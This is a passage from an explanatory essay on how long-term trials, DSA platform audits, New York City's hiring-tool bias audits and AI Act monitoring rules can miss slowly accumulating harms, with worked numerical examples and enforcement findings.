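| Pattern | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.01 a week | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Levels off | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Halves every four weeks | 0.04 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

After a year, the first pattern would be a serious harm and the third would be no harm. At four weeks they are identical, and all three patterns fit within the confidence interval that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health. Their result is good evidence against a large, fast effect on the average person, but it can't rule out a slow one.

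We can't simply extend the trend, either. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week in that trial. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year on a 100-point scale, so it has to level off, but four weeks of data don't show where.

If a harm does accumulate, a longer trial can be much smaller. About 60 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect of 0.52 in the table. But keeping the groups intact for a year is difficult. People drop out, and those assigned to do without a chatbot may start using one anyway. A third of the British participants had already turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. The company that runs the chatbot may also replace the model halfway through.

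Even a perfect year-long trial might miss harms that depend on everyone using a system at once. If a researcher pays one teenager to leave an app while all her friends stay on it, the trial measures how being left out affects her.

Platforms could solve some of these problems by withholding a new feature from a small random group of users for several years. Twitter did something like this when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. Its researchers later used the group to measure which politicians' posts the algorithm amplified. Twitter could also have asked the group a few questions each year about sleep, mood and friends.

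## Audits required by law

Few companies would choose to compare groups of their own users for several years and publish the results. A law can require a company to look for harm, and can give outsiders the right to check its records. Three laws do some of this for systems where gradual harm is likely.

| | EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | New York City Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, Article 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
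| What it covers | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Tools that screen people for jobs or promotion | High-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit |
| Who checks | The company, then an auditor it hires | An auditor that the employer or vendor hires | The company that provides the system |
| How often | Every year | Every year | Throughout the system's life |
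| What the public gets | The risk assessment and audit report, with redactions | A summary with impact ratios | No regular report |

### The duty to assess risk

Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include illegal content, threats to elections, harm to minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender system, the algorithm that picks what each user sees, contributes to it. Article 35 then requires measures that effectively reduce the risks. Neither article requires a risk to be tied to a specific event, so a harm with no clear start can count as a systemic risk.

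TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how a company can describe a gradual harm without measuring it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok acknowledged that watching similar videos repeatedly may damage wellbeing even if every video obeys its rules. But TikTok grouped this risk with dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others, and rated the whole group "medium-high" before its safety measures and "medium" after them.

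The evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Videos about feeling sad don't break any rules, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a lonely teenager 40 sad ones in a row. Its main safeguard against this is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but, as Isola points out, the assessment leaves out how much repetition the software allows. A more useful figure would be the share of minors for whom sad videos made up more than, say, a third of the day's feed, calculated the same way every month.

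### How auditors test the platforms

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors have a right to all relevant data and can question staff, which outside researchers usually can't do. For each duty, they reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative.

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from that round. The auditors used a general standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, and watched or repeated procedures. This approach works much less well for a recommender system that keeps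 learning from new data than for a company's approval of invoices, which will probably run the same way next month unless somebody changes it.

The tests concerning minors were weak. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditors wrote that the company distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but they published no error rate or method. Meta's auditors accepted a user's stated age as sufficient for reasonable certainty, so a 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth year counts as an adult. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

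On wellbeing, the auditors mostly checked paperwork. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its risks, but finds no sign that EY estimated any of the risks itself. For Facebook, EY copied its standard from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation.

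EY also stated that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how YouTube's algorithms work or how the company monitors them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. These audits were not designed to detect whether a feed's recommendations harm people over several months.

### What the audits concluded

A negative conclusion on any one duty makes an audit's overall opinion negative, so the overall results look severe. For the second round, which covered 2024 and 2025, KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive with comments and one fully positive. It found the recurring problems in terms and conditions, the handling of reports about illegal content, and transparency reporting. The most common failure, found in 43% of audit reports, was not promptly telling people what the platform had decided about content they reported, which an auditor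 can check by comparing dates.

The conclusions on systemic risk were much milder. In the first round, most were positive or positive with comments, and Albert found that only X received any negative ones. For TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and AliExpress, the auditors gave no opinion on the main duties because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was already investigating them. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to withhold an opinion for this reason. KPMG also gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors. The published audits therefore contained the least information about wellbeing on the platforms where regulators suspected a problem.

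X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions despite an open investigation and found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender system. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so readers cannot tell from the audits whether X improved on them.

Admitting uncertainty may also have counted against a platform. KPMG reported that it couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes to TikTok's recommender system during the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube passed even though its claims came with no supporting figures. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in these results, but it rests on only four reports.

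The audits are also slow. According to Google, EY's second audits of its services covered June 1, 2024 to May 31, 2025, and EY finished them on August 27, 2025. The second round of reports came out that November. A harm that began in June 2024 could therefore take almost 18 months to appear in a published audit, even if the auditor noticed it. The third round is due in late 2026.

### The Commission's own investigations

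The Commission has gone much further than the auditors. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, call this the first enforcement action to target a platform's harmful design rather than illegal content, data protection or competition.

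In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) reported a similar preliminary finding and again mentioned minors' use at night, about which Meta already had information. Two weeks later, the Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) addressed unsafe settings for minors' accounts.

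The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 6, 2026) is the finding closest to gradual harm. It concerns repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) adds that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because TikTok gives more weight to how long someone watches. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to test its algorithm regularly. Repeated outside audits by Mosnar and colleagues also found that viewing time shaped the feed more than anything else the accounts did.

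The Commission could look at internal data and documents, and it also interviewed experts and reviewed published research. The auditors had a right to much of the same data. The two differed mainly in the question they asked. An auditor checking whether TikTok followed its procedure for rating risks has no reason to ask for a chart of teenagers' use at 2 a.m.

None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) considers the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable.

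The public summaries also don't estimate how many people the feeds have harmed, or how badly. If the Commission confirms its findings, it will have shown that the companies failed to assess and reduce a risk. This is easier to prove than that the feeds made people ill, and it is probably a sensible standard, since trials of social media have found small and uncertain average effects. The Commission has also been slow, taking almost 26 months from opening its case against Meta in May 2024 to reach the preliminary finding on addictive design.

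Outsiders can sometimes be faster, though they lack the internal data. The German consumer federation vzbv examined Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and its *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026) concludes that all five violate the DSA's rules on protecting minors. This is a campaigning organisation's reading of the law.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data for studying systemic risks. Those who meet certain conditions can ask a platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. For data that isn't public, they apply to a national regulator, which checks whether they are independent, can keep the data secure and need it. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

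The detailed rules for the second route have applied since October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers might request include what individual users saw and did over time, and the results of experiments that a platform ran before launching a feature. Such data could be more useful for studying gradual harm than the audits are, because a researcher could follow the same accounts for three years or reanalyse a randomised trial that the company never published.

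Researchers have already had difficulty using the simpler route. *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* reports a preliminary finding that Meta's and TikTok's "burdensome" procedures often leave researchers with partial or unreliable data.

Missing data is especially problematic when studying trends. Suppose a platform gives a researcher 90% of its posts about dieting from January and 60% of those from December. If the actual number of posts rises from 900 to 1,200, the researcher will see it fall from 810 to 720.

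### New York City's yearly impact ratio

New York City's law is far more specific about what the auditor must calculate. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

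The law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a pass or fail. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. This can hide a gap if the employer interviews only the best. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart:

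| | Favoured group | Other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (the audit's measure) | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| In the top 10% (who get interviews) | 11.74% | 8.26% | 0.70 |

The published ratio would be comfortably above 0.8, while the ratio for interviews would be well below it.

Pooling data from several employers can also hide gaps, as it did in the study of 156 employers' hiring data, but the city allows it. An employer that contributed its own data or has never used the tool can rely on a pooled audit. The auditor can also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

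A yearly average can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose a tool's ratio is 0.95 in January 2026 and falls by 0.02 every month, while the favoured group's pass rate and the number of applicants stay constant. The ratio drops below 0.8 in September and reaches 0.73 in December, but the ratio for the whole year is 0.84. If the decline continues, the 2027 audit will give 0.60, and the employer will publish that result in January 2028, 16 months after the tool first fell below the 0.8 threshold. Even this assumes that each audit uses the latest year's data, and the city's rules don't specify what period the data must cover. The tool may also have changed completely in the meantime, as several language models did within months of an outside audit.

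Most employers seem to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses such a tool.

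The few published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring in the city. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published results are probably better than the unpublished ones.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

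Complaints were never likely to work here, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them.

### Monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the continuous monitoring that some hospitals use. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements, which cover accuracy and, for systems that keep learning, the risk of feedback loops. Where relevant, providers must also study how their systems interact with other AI systems. This could matter for a hiring process with several automated stages, though the provider of one stage may have no data on the others.

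Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models specifies how to analyse monitoring data. A provider could compare each quarter with the one before, or every quarter with the results at release. Both would count as monitoring, but the quarter-to-quarter comparison can miss a slow decline, as in the earlier hospital example. The original text of Article 72 required the Commission to produce a binding template for monitoring plans, which might have settled which comparison to use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance.

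The Act also requires companies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden failure, but an auditor can reconstruct a three-year decline only if the provider kept its logs for much longer.

As reported, the July 2026 amendment that delayed most incident reporting also delayed monitoring. Article 72 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on don't apply until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Ragnedda and Ruiu see the delay as a chance to improve what the Act's assessments cover.

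Even after those dates, most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to gradual harm, because a credit model that slowly loses accuracy as its customers change could stay exempt as long as its design stays the same.

### Who pays the auditor

The usual objection to these audits is that the company chooses and pays the people who judge it. Under the DSA, the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and has to stop after ten consecutive years. These safeguards don't prevent a company from replacing a critical auditor after one year, as X did.

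A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that how auditors are paid affects their reports. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year trial reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to a random half of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment contributed by itself.

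Having regulators assign the DSA's auditors would not be enough, because even an independent auditor would have to decide what to measure to judge whether TikTok has "effectively" reduced harm to wellbeing. A pollution reading, by contrast, has a right answer that someone else can check. A precise measure isn't enough either, as New York shows. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit which accepts the system's objective may make an unequal policy look technically sound.

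The first argument for legally required audits is access. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that outsiders can run meaningful audits without a platform's help, but that its support makes precise, general and causal findings much more feasible. For example, the company can look up how many real teenagers saw the content shown to a simulated account.

The yearly record also has some value, even where the audits are weak. Holznagel notes that the audits revealed companies' own benchmarks. Facebook, for example, starts to treat someone as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. That may be too lenient, but it is now a public baseline, so anyone can see if Meta raises the number to ten.

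The argument from liability is the hardest to assess. A company that gives the Commission misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, a penalty that doesn't apply to a misleading blog post. But liability can also keep auditors quiet. Albert thinks they withhold opinions partly because a later Commission decision might contradict those opinions and expose them to legal claims. Auditors would have less to fear if the Commission named a few figures that every platform had to report in the same way each year, such as minors' use between midnight and 5 a.m. They could then confirm that the figures were accurate and leave the Commission to decide whether they were too high.
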